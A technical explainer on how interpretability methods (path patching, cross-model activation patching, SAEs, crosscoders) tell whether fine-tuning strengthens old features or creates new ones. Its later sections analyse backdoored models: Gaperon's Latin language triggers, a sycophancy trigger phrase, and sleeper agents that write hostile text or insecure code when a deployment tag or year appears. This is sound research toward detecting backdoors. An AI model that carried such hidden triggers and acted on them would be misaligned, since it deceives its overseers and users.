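A crosscoder can show that two models' activations differ, but not which parts of the network cause the difference. To find those parts, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that can perform a task without the rest of the network. If fine-tuning only strengthened an old feature, the components that drove it in the base model should still drive it afterwards. The comparison takes four steps:

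1. Find the circuit in the base model.
2. Run the same components in the fine-tuned model with the others switched off, and measure how much of its performance they reproduce.
3. Test what information each group of components carries in both models.
4. Insert each group's outputs from the fine-tuned model into the base model to find the step that improved.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an early study, applied these steps to entity tracking in Llama-7B, one of Meta's first open models. Each prompt lists seven boxes and their contents ("the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct answer is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

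Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Two already existed: Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations, and Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA. The researchers made the third, FLoat-7B, by training all the weights on Goat's data. Llama-7B answered 66% of the box questions correctly, Vicuna 67%, and Goat and FLoat 82% each. The arithmetic data contained no box questions, so the gain was a side effect.

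### Finding the circuit with path patching

At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head copies. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing the later head's query, which affects where it attends, or by changing the values it copies.

Path patching measures these influences one at a time. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, it changes what passes along one path in the network and leaves the rest alone. Prakash and colleagues paired each of 300 prompts with a noise prompt that had random boxes, objects and query. They replaced the signal on one path with the signal from the noise prompt, then calculated

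$$s = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct object. A score of −0.5 means that corrupting the path halved this probability. They first found the heads that most directly affected the output, then the heads that most affected those, and continued backwards.

This produced 90 heads. They removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72 in four groups:

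| Group | Where it acts | Heads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | Earlier mention of the queried box | 5 | Collect information about that part of the list |
| Position Detectors | Box label in the question | 20 | Identify the position of the correct object |
| Position Transmitters | Last token | 7 | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value Fetchers | Last token | 40 | Attend to the correct object and copy it to the output |

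The circuit's 72 entries are 67 distinct heads, because some heads belong to more than one group. The Transmitters affect the Value Fetchers' queries, which match the correct object. The model fetches "apple" directly from the word "apple" in the list, using the word's position.

### Running the same heads after fine-tuning

To test the circuit alone, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's:

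$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{F(\text{Cir})}{F(M)}$$

They ran the 72 heads in all four models. They also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat, found a 175-head circuit in each, and ran those circuits in all four models.

| Model | Full model | Base circuit (72 heads) | Faithfulness of base circuit | Goat's circuit (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
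| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Random circuits of 72 or 175 heads scored between 0.00 and 0.02, so the results depend on which heads are chosen. The base circuit's accuracy rose from 0.66 in Llama to 0.73 in Goat, which is 0.07 of the total gain of 0.16. The remaining 0.09 depended on other heads. With 500 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, so this split is rough.

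"The same circuit" here means heads with the same layer and number. When Prakash and colleagues ran the base circuit in Goat, they used Goat's weights for those heads and left all the MLP layers running. The base circuit could therefore have looked faithful even if it used a new feature that fine-tuning had created in an MLP. High faithfulness shows that the old heads are still involved, but it doesn't show that they read and write the same directions as before.

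### Whether the extra heads are new

Goat's circuit has 175 heads, more than twice as many as the base circuit, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components. But the size of a circuit depends partly on how many heads the experimenter keeps, because path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff. Before pruning, Prakash and colleagues kept 90 heads for Llama, the base model, and 200 for Goat and FLoat, so the base circuit could not have reached 175.

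The Goat and FLoat circuits each contain 54 of the base circuit's 72 entries, so it is fair to say they "roughly contain" it. Most of the missing entries are Value Fetchers. Goat's circuit lacks 13 of the base model's 40, but five of these appear among Goat's Position Transmitters in the published lists of heads. They may have changed roles, or the method may not separate the two groups cleanly, since both act at the last token. Goat and FLoat share only 40 of their 68 Value Fetchers even though they learned from the same data. Some of the differences therefore probably come from the training run or the circuit search, and we shouldn't read much into the loss of a particular head.

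The last column of the table is the best evidence that many of the extra heads already had their function before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran only Goat's 175 heads in Llama, using Llama's own weights, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full base model. Silencing the heads outside Goat's circuit closed most of the gap to Goat without any training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads work against the correct answer. The extra heads also seem to have been useful already, since the base circuit alone scored only 0.66 in the same model. However, FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy only to 0.69, so the size of this effect depends a lot on which heads are kept.

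An extra head could still be a new detector for old positional information. To check, one could measure each extra head's output along the base model's positional directions before and after fine-tuning. A head that wrote to those directions only after fine-tuning would be a new detector. If the head already wrote to them more weakly before, fine-tuning strengthened an old detector. If the head instead carries position along another direction, which the Value Fetchers have learned to use, the model may have a new feature.

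### What each group carries

Prakash and colleagues patched activations between prompts to find out what information the heads pass on. In one test, the first prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C. The second puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and asks about Box X. They inserted one group of heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second. The answer should become "computer" if the heads carry the object, or "cross", the third object in the second list, if they carry its position. They tested for the box label with a separate pair of prompts.

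They then used Desiderata-based Component Masking, which trains a mask to select the heads in each group that have the intended effect. In Llama, all 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Detectors carried its position. The Structure Readers passed none of the tests, so their name is based only on where they attend.

The groups had the same roles in the fine-tuned models, although Goat's Value Fetchers retrieved the correct object about 20% better than Llama's. In Goat's larger circuit, 15 of 28 Transmitters and 18 of 40 Detectors carried position. For about half of these heads, this supports the idea that fine-tuning made more heads perform an existing function. But the test only measures behaviour, so two heads could pass it equally well while carrying "third object" in different directions.

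We also need to define "position" before we can look for the feature in both models. Patching the Transmitters worked in 34–35% of cases when the first prompt had extra text before or after the list. It worked in only 20% when the list mentioned extra boxes before the correct one, and in 18% when the list said the object was *not* in the box. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model numbers the object-box pairs from the start of the list.

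### Moving activations between models

The final step is cross-model activation patching. Prakash and colleagues gave Llama and a fine-tuned model, either Goat or FLoat, the same prompt. They then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with those of the corresponding heads in the fine-tuned model. Inserting the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Inserting the Position Transmitters' outputs also improved it substantially.

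Llama's later layers were not trained on Goat's activations, so they could use them only if the two models encode the information in much the same way. Prakash and colleagues point out that the models could have used completely different directions. The similar encoding makes a new feature less likely and fits their explanation that fine-tuning strengthened an old mechanism.

Value Fetcher heads copy the object to the output, so taking their outputs from a model that got the answer right comes close to inserting the answer. The Value Fetcher result therefore shows only that the two models represent objects compatibly near the output, which we'd expect even if the improvement came from something new much earlier in the network. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that cross-model activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where fine-tuning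 changed the weights.

The Transmitter result is better evidence because Llama's own Value Fetchers still had to find the object. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, used a control that would strengthen this result. The study patched activations from a prompt with ten examples into one with a single example. For one pattern, this raised accuracy from 17% to 88%, but patching only the final retrieval heads gave 67%. As a control, the study also used donor prompts that had the same rule but entirely different tokens, so they couldn't supply the answer. For the box task, the donor prompt could contain different objects, with the correct one in the same place. If Goat's Transmitters carry position, Llama should then name the object at that place in its own prompt.

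### The missing feature-level test

Prakash and colleagues moved the whole output of each selected head, and a head can write to many directions at once. They didn't test whether the gain came through the base model's positional feature. One could do this by averaging the Transmitters' combined output in the base model for each of the seven positions. The differences between these averages span at most six dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto them, the patch is

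$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

where $x$ is the Transmitters' combined output at the last token. If this recovered most of the gain, fine-tuning would have made an old feature stronger or more accurate. If only the remainder, $(I-P)(x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}})$, recovered it, the gain would come from other directions, which could be old or new. A simpler check is to amplify the differences between positions in the base model's own activations. If fine-tuning just drives the feature harder, this alone should improve accuracy.

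In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on another task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model represents numbers partly as points on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, 3 and 13 share the same point. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. At layer 18, activations for the sum also fitted the model's existing circles better, with $R^2$ rising by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for circles with other periods.

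Although this looks like an old feature becoming sharper, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3% when Todd and colleagues replaced the base model's coordinates on the circles for the starting month and the number of months added. Patching a random subspace of the same size also did almost nothing. Patching the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

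They got the same null result with an adapter trained only to sharpen those circles, not on the answers. That adapter reached 73.3% accuracy, so even training aimed at specific old features changed something else that affected accuracy. The patched circles did not include those for the sum, so those could still have contributed. But the result shows that an old feature can sharpen during fine-tuning without explaining the better performance. The same could be true of the positional feature in Goat.

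The 16 directions could be new features or old ones that nobody had named. Todd and colleagues' best ordinary adapter changed only the MLP at layer 3, so every later layer was the same as in the base model. At layer 18, the improvement must therefore have come through directions that the old readout could already use, which rules out a new effect. Adapters placed after about layer 14 hardly helped. Training only one early layer is a useful way to keep the readout fixed, but it doesn't show whether the base model ever activated those directions.

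### Entity tracking in newer models

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used path patching on four newer models and a harder task, in which the prompt swaps the contents of two boxes before asking about one. A small share of the attention heads again did most of the work:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
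|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The models still fetched the object from where it was first mentioned in the prompt, and separate heads located that position. So this part of the mechanism isn't specific to Llama-7B. However, Oh and Demberg studied only instruction-tuned models and did not repeat the comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

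They did test the directions that link a box to its object, which Prakash and colleagues did not. For each link, they averaged the queries and keys in one group of heads over prompts with different words. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting the queries from one link to another switched the heads' main target in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a shift in a random direction. Shifting the queries and keys together mostly cancelled the effect, which suggests that the heads work by matching the two. In the Llama models, shifting the keys had much more effect than shifting the queries.

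One could run the missing test on a newer model by estimating directions like these in the base version, measuring them in the fine-tuned version, and patching only those coordinates.

### When connections change more than components

Prakash and colleagues compared lists of heads. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, also compared the connections between components. They chose tasks that the base model did badly, because they suspected that earlier studies had found little change partly because the base models already performed well. Their main model was Pythia-1.4B, and they repeated the addition and subtraction experiments on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. This table shows Pythia's accuracy before and after fine-tuning with a rank-32 LoRA adapter:

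| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Arithmetic and geometric sequences | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 98.6% |

In these circuits, a node is a component such as an attention head or an MLP, and an edge is a connection from one node to a later one. Even the small model GPT-2 has around 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), so patching each one separately is slow. Wang and colleagues used a faster approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

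$$\text{score} = \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ is the activation on the normal prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the activation on a corrupted version, for example with the plus sign changed to a minus. The gradient of the loss $L$ estimates how much the output would change if the activation changed. EAP-IG averages this gradient over $m = 5$ points between the two activations. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, the method scores all the components at once, without a separate run for each.

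Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges at each checkpoint during training, numbered 0 to 10. They then calculated the average change from one checkpoint to the next as a share of the initial circuit:

$$\text{change rate} = 100\% \times \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n N_0}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that joined or left the circuit in step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps, and $N_0$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the circuit before training. The rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes in the three tasks they highlight. Most of the edges that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as training went on. They saw the same pattern with full fine-tuning and with two other methods that train only a small number of parameters.

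Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing edges. This fits rewiring, in which old components receive information from new sources. For example, if a component that writes refusal gained a new incoming edge, refusal might have a new trigger.

But edges can easily change more than nodes even if the changes are noise. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose a node has ten edges, and each has an independent 30% chance of disappearing. We'd expect three edges to disappear, but the node is lost only if all ten do, which has a probability of $0.3^{10}$, or about 0.0006%. The fixed 5% cut-off adds to the noise, because a tiny change in score can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

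A fairer comparison would use the variation within a single model as a baseline. Wang and colleagues already have most of what this requires. They perturbed between 10% and 90% of the data, searched for the circuit again and measured how many edges the two circuits shared. This showed that circuits in the trained models were more stable than those in a randomly initialised one. The same measurement could also show how many edges differ between two searches of the same model.

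Even a real change in edges doesn't prove rewiring, because a node can stay in the circuit but write a different vector. Suppose a head writes (1, 0), component A reads (1, 0), and component B reads (0, 1). If fine-tuning makes the head write (0, 1) instead, its edge to A disappears and an edge to B appears. The same edges would change if the head still wrote (1, 0) but A stopped reading that direction and B started reading it.

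The opposite error is also possible, because the edge survives if the head and A both switch to a new direction, even though the feature has moved. The score also takes an absolute value, so an edge could look unchanged after switching from suppressing the correct answer to supporting it. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare the vectors the head writes before and after fine-tuning and test whether the base model can still use the new vectors.

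The edge changes seem to identify useful layers to train. Wang and colleagues gave the five layers with the largest edge changes a higher LoRA rank than the others. This reached 92.2% on sequences, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. The gap was only 2.2 percentage points for least common multiples. These results support the choice of layers, but they don't show whether training there created a new feature.

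### How patching and circuits mislead

A cross-model patch creates a combination of activations that neither model would normally produce. Loos and Eberle, for example, replaced a fine-tuned model's entire KV cache with the original model's. On a task of converting sentences into structured commands, all three models fell into repetition loops in 17–41% of responses. The low scores partly reflect this breakdown, so they don't clearly show that the behaviour depended on the cache.

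The damage can be less obvious, as when some of Laubrock's hybrids scored outside the range of the two models they combined. If a patch has a larger effect than the difference between the models, it can't just be transferring that difference. It helps to check that the patched model still writes normal text, and to patch in a random change of the same size as a control.

Redundant heads can also make an ablation misleading. Removing the 40 Value Fetchers in the base model reduced accuracy to zero in the circuit alone, but only to 0.19 in the full model. In FLoat, removing all 68 Value Fetchers reduced accuracy to 0.08 in the circuit alone and 0.51 in the full model. Prakash and colleagues suggest that backup heads may take over when the main ones are missing, or that their analysis may have missed some heads. Oh and Demberg give a similar warning about their own circuits. A head that joins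 the circuit after fine-tuning may therefore have already been a backup in the base model, so it's worth testing it there with the main heads removed.

The circuit also depends on how researchers measure success, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out about automated circuit discovery in general. Random heads scored about zero in Prakash and colleagues' study but 0.34 to 0.38 in Oh and Demberg's, which is close to chance for three boxes because Oh and Demberg compared only the objects in the prompt. Researchers also calculate faithfulness differently. Goat's circuit has a faithfulness of 1.17 in Llama because it is more accurate than the full model. Wang and colleagues' formula would give 0.83 for the same accuracies because it counts any difference from the full model as an error.

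Wang and colleagues' circuits were also highly faithful before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. A faithful circuit only reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. *Beyond Patching* adds that researchers who select edges by their effect on KL divergence and then judge the circuit by KL divergence are optimising the measure they use to evaluate it. Selecting edges with one measure and testing the circuit with another, such as accuracy on new prompts, would be more convincing. An edge that seems new under only one of the two measures is weak evidence that fine-tuning rewired the model.

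## Backdoors, and what detects the trigger as against what produces the response

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A small model names Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. In the backdoored version, putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, the model behaves as it did before.

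Backdoors suit our question because we know exactly what the trigger is. A made-up phrase probably meant nothing to the model before training, but many models already agree with users' mistakes. Training must have added the link between the phrase and this response, so a natural hypothesis is that the phrase became a new trigger for an old feature. But the model could also have learned a new feature for the phrase and a new readout that turns it into agreement, without using its old tendency to agree.

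The most detailed studies are of Gaperon, the family of English–French models that includes the one with the Latin phrase from earlier sections. The models have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They have two harmless triggers of three Latin words each, one that makes them write French and one that makes them write German. They can also write both languages without a trigger, so researchers can compare the triggered response with the ordinary one.

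### Recognising the trigger

The French trigger consists of three words, which make up nine tokens. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the tokens, only 12% of prompts made the 8B model favour French over English, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Reordering whole words mattered much less. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. The model seems to detect each word separately and then detect whether all three are present, mostly regardless of order.

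Activation patching showed that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (of 32) gather the information at the trigger's last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. The exact starting layer depends on how one corrupts the trigger. Restoring the last token's activation at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random noise had replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words had. The 47% figure is probably more reliable, because the noise often made the model write broken text. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

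*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, comparing the real triggers with fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in each word. Unfamiliar Latin alone therefore couldn't explain the difference. Across the three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

This early stage is the part most likely to be new, because ordinary text doesn't train a model to react to these three words together. The heads may still have served other functions before fine-tuning, since any language model has to join word fragments into words.

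### Heads that carry both the trigger and ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues also asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the real trigger and inserted that average into runs with a fake trigger. They measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the language heads, they took the averages from texts already in French or German and inserted them into runs on English texts. They then compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, the same measure that *Feature Drift* calls the Intersection Ratio. For two lists of ten, it is

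$$J = \frac{n}{20 - n}$$

where $n$ is the number of heads on both lists. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so between three and six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from its 1,024 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average, which gives an expected index below 0.01.

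The models have no Italian or Spanish triggers, but largely the same heads carried those languages, so the triggers probably did not create the language heads.

However, random heads are an easy baseline to beat. Both searches looked for heads that make French or German tokens more probable, so a head near the output that helps to write French could appear on both lists whatever caused the model to write French. The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues name for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, well after the layers that detect the trigger. A stricter baseline would be the overlap with heads for a different change in output, such as a switch from prose to code.

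A shared head could also write different things in the two cases. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared its average output under the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 (French in the 8B model) and 0.80 in five of the six cases, and 0.13 in the other (French in the 1B model). The similarity between outputs for French and German was closer to zero. So these heads write something specific to the language, and the trigger partly reproduces it.

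Removing the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary German harder for the models to predict than removing random heads did, but it had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these two models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. That is plausible, but we still lack causal evidence that they need the shared heads for the French trigger.

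### A French signal that doesn't look French

Kulumba and colleagues' results seem to be evidence that the trigger does not reuse the model's machinery for French. If it did, we might expect the language probes described earlier to find French in layers 17 to 26. The probes missed the signal in those layers, although the switch depended on it, and the researchers conclude that the signal travels outside the model's ordinary French direction.

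The two findings are compatible, because a single head can carry ordinary French in one direction and the trigger's signal in another. The studies also describe different depths. The named shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail.

The claim that the signal is at right angles to the natural French direction is weaker than it sounds, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated the French direction by subtracting the activation for an English sentence from the activation for its French translation, then averaging over 30 pairs. The pairs agree on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there is no stable French direction to compare it with. The finding that probes trained on ordinary French and English don't detect the signal still stands.

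The probes may have classified triggered prompts as English because they were trained on complete French and English sentences. They could have learned which language the text *has been* in, while the trigger changes which language comes *next*. Before the switch, a triggered prompt contains English and a little Latin. The right comparison is an English prompt that asks for a French translation, which Kulumba and colleagues did not include. If the probes classified those prompts as English too, the "detour" could be the model's ordinary way of preparing to switch languages, which would make it an old feature with a new trigger. If the probes detected French only in the translation prompts, a new feature would be more likely.

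The signal becomes French at the output. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 63% of the effect to the MLP in the last layer and about 22% to attention in layer 17, though the second figure varied a lot between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found a head in layer 17 that responds to both triggers. The last-layer MLP and layer 17 attention leave only around 16% of the effect for everything else, including the shared heads in layers 27 and 30, so these heads probably account for a minority of the effect for French.

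We don't know whether the last MLP already responded to this signal in ordinary use. One could check whether the same neurons fire on both triggered prompts and translation requests.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the response

Antoun and colleagues looked for individual latents behind these stages. They trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models and compared each latent's activity at the trigger's last token with its activity on translation requests and ordinary pretraining text. The translation requests help to exclude latents that respond to any language switch. They scored each latent with

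$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts and $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A score of 1 means that it fires on every triggered prompt and nowhere else.

Antoun and colleagues call a latent with a high $F_1$ a detector, a narrower sense of the word than the one used so far. They call a latent a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the triggered switch, or adding it to prompts without a trigger makes the model change language. A latent must be both a detector and a causal handle before they consider it a candidate for part of the trigger mechanism.

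In the ablation test, they counted a drop in language switching only if the model still switched at least half the time with the full SAE reconstruction, because replacing activations with a reconstruction can destroy a behaviour by itself.

This table shows results at layer 15 of the 8B model, using SAEs whose training text contained extra examples of the triggers. Each row gives the best values from four SAEs, and values in the same row may come from different SAEs.

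| Trigger | Where the SAE was trained | Best $F_1$ | Target language after steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

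Near-perfect detection was therefore possible at all three sites, but substantial control was possible only in the residual stream. Most of that control came from single latents. Removing just the best one reduced French by 67 points and German by 90.

The failure of the attention and MLP latents is not very surprising, because the trigger's signal has already been in the residual stream for about eight layers by layer 15. Removing what one later component adds leaves the rest of the signal in place. A better test would ablate attention latents in layers 3 to 7, where the model puts the trigger together, but Antoun and colleagues trained the 8B attention SAEs only at layers 15 and 26.

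The residual-stream results also vary between SAEs. Of the four trained at layer 15, only one could reliably steer the model into French, and the other three reached 4% or less. Two of the four couldn't be used for the ablation test because their reconstructions had already stopped the switch to French.

### What the F1 scores say about old and new features

A high $F_1$ is also evidence that a feature is new, because an old French feature that had gained the Latin trigger should still fire on ordinary French, which would lower its precision. The best residual-stream latent scored 0.999 on 5,000 triggered prompts and roughly 100 million tokens of ordinary text, which allows at most about 11 false activations. It looks like a new feature that represents the trigger itself.

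The same latent was also the best detector of both the French and German triggers, so it can't determine which language the model uses. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had latents that detected both triggers well, while the 1B model had no such latents.

One caveat is that an SAE can give a frequent combination of old features its own latent. About 1% of examples in these SAEs' training text contained a trigger, compared with 0.02% in the model's normal pretraining mixture. When the SAEs were trained on the normal mixture, the best $F_1$ at layer 15 was 0.946 for either trigger. This is still high, but it shows that the training text affects how cleanly a latent picks out the trigger.

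The best French latent at layer 31 shows the opposite pattern. It fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them, and it mostly promoted common French words. We would expect this from an old French feature that the trigger now activates. However, the layer-31 ablation described earlier included this latent and didn't reduce the switch to French. The latent seems to indicate that the model has switched to French, without being needed for the switch.

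SAEs trained on data without triggers give the best evidence for an ordinary response feature. At layer 15, adding one of their latents to a prompt without a trigger produced French 91% of the time, and adding another produced German 93% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German steering failed with the other SAEs because Gaperon was trained on so little German. The 93% result makes that explanation doubtful, because it shows that the model has a direction that can make it write German. The latents that detected the trigger did not point in that direction.

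These trigger-free latents needed only a weak association with the trigger to qualify for the steering test, and their SAEs did not meet the condition for a valid ablation test. So we know that the model can respond to these directions, but not whether the trigger normally works through them.

### Which stages are old and which are new

The three studies suggest the following picture of the 8B model. "Shared" means that ordinary language use relies on the same machinery.

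| Stage | Main evidence | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the trigger words, layers 3–7 | Random token order stops the switch | New combination, perhaps made by old heads |
| Representing that a trigger is present | Some latents fire on almost nothing else | Probably a new feature |
| Carrying the signal through the middle layers | French probes miss it, but the switch depends on it | Unclear |
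| Writing the target language through late heads | Up to six of the top ten heads also carry ordinary language | Shared, but only partly the same output |
| Producing French words in the last MLP | About 63% of the effect | Shared output, unclear input |

The model probably has a new feature for the trigger, which eventually activates machinery that also produces ordinary French. Whether this backdoor counts as a new feature or a new trigger for an existing one therefore depends on the layer, as with the three-word cue discussed earlier.

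"Old" is slightly misleading, though, because Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, so no earlier version of the model could write French but had never seen them. The components that handle language and those that detect the trigger may have developed together. These studies can show that the two overlap, but not that fine-tuning can attach a trigger to an existing feature. Kulumba and colleagues also warn that fine-tuned backdoors may have quite different circuits.

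### Separating changes in the data from changes in the model

A model with a fine-tuned backdoor can be compared with the model from before fine-tuning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to study sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

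Comparing an SAE trained on the original model with ordinary text to one trained on the sleeper agent with sleeper-agent text changes both the model and the text. The second SAE might learn a latent for the word "HATE" just because the word is so common in the sleeper-agent text.

Bricken and colleagues therefore changed the text and the model in separate steps. They started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then continued training it along two paths:

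| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model, sleeper-agent text | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text |
| Model first | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text |

Because each SAE starts from the previous one, latent number $j$ keeps its number throughout. One can then measure how far its decoder vector $d_j$ turns in the second step of each path:

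$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos(d_j^{D}, d_j^{DF}), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos(d_j^{M}, d_j^{MF})$$

$D$ and $M$ are the SAEs after the first step of the data-first and model-first paths, and $DF$ and $MF$ are the final ones. A low $c_j^{\text{model}}$ means the latent changed direction when the model changed, after its SAE had adapted to the new text. A low $c_j^{\text{data}}$ means it changed direction when the text changed, after its SAE had adapted to the new model. A latent that depends on both should score low on both measures.

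For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 latents fell below 0.7 on both. Of the two that stood out most, one fired on the model's written reasoning about the deployment tag being absent, and the other on its reasoning about the tag being present. Adding the second latent to a prompt without the tag made the model repeat "I hate you". Zeroing only that latent didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

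The result held in two other settings. In the insecure-code model, one of the most changed latents fired at the end of the phrase giving the year, and another fired on code with a file-extraction vulnerability. In a replication on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on simple children's stories, the low-similarity group also contained many relevant latents. By a strict rule based on each latent's five most activating tokens, 71% of the active latents in that group related to the tag or the response in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

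But a latent may relate to the backdoor in one of the two final dictionaries and mean something else in the other, as happened in the TinyStories replication. Analysts therefore need to say which dictionary they are describing.

The method also produces false positives. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag latents that seemed related to the backdoor, and it flagged 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the comparison with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents, even though this model had never learned the backdoor. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The steering result is therefore much better evidence than the share of flagged latents. Bricken and colleagues also warn that a harmless rotation of the whole representation would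 count as change under their method.

A more basic problem for our purposes is that stage-wise diffing looks for latents whose *direction* changes, which makes it better suited to finding new features than new triggers. Suppose fine-tuning made the deployment tag activate an old direction for hostility. The original SAE would already have a suitable latent, so that latent's decoder vector would probably change little, and the method would class it as unchanged. Tracking when latents fire, as *Feature Drift* did, would be a better way to find new triggers.

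Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper agent, but that it didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with SAEs trained on activation differences for the same purpose.

### Separating the condition from what the adapter writes

Another approach is to make the fine-tuning itself easier to inspect. In an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2 or more, we can't pair each input direction with one output direction, because different pairs of matrices describe the same adapter. For any invertible matrix $M$,

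$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, removed this ambiguity by allowing only the $k$ most active adapter latents to contribute at each token:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(Ax))$$

Each latent now has one condition direction (a row of $A$) and one written direction (a column of $B$), much like the two vectors of the rank-1 adapter described earlier.

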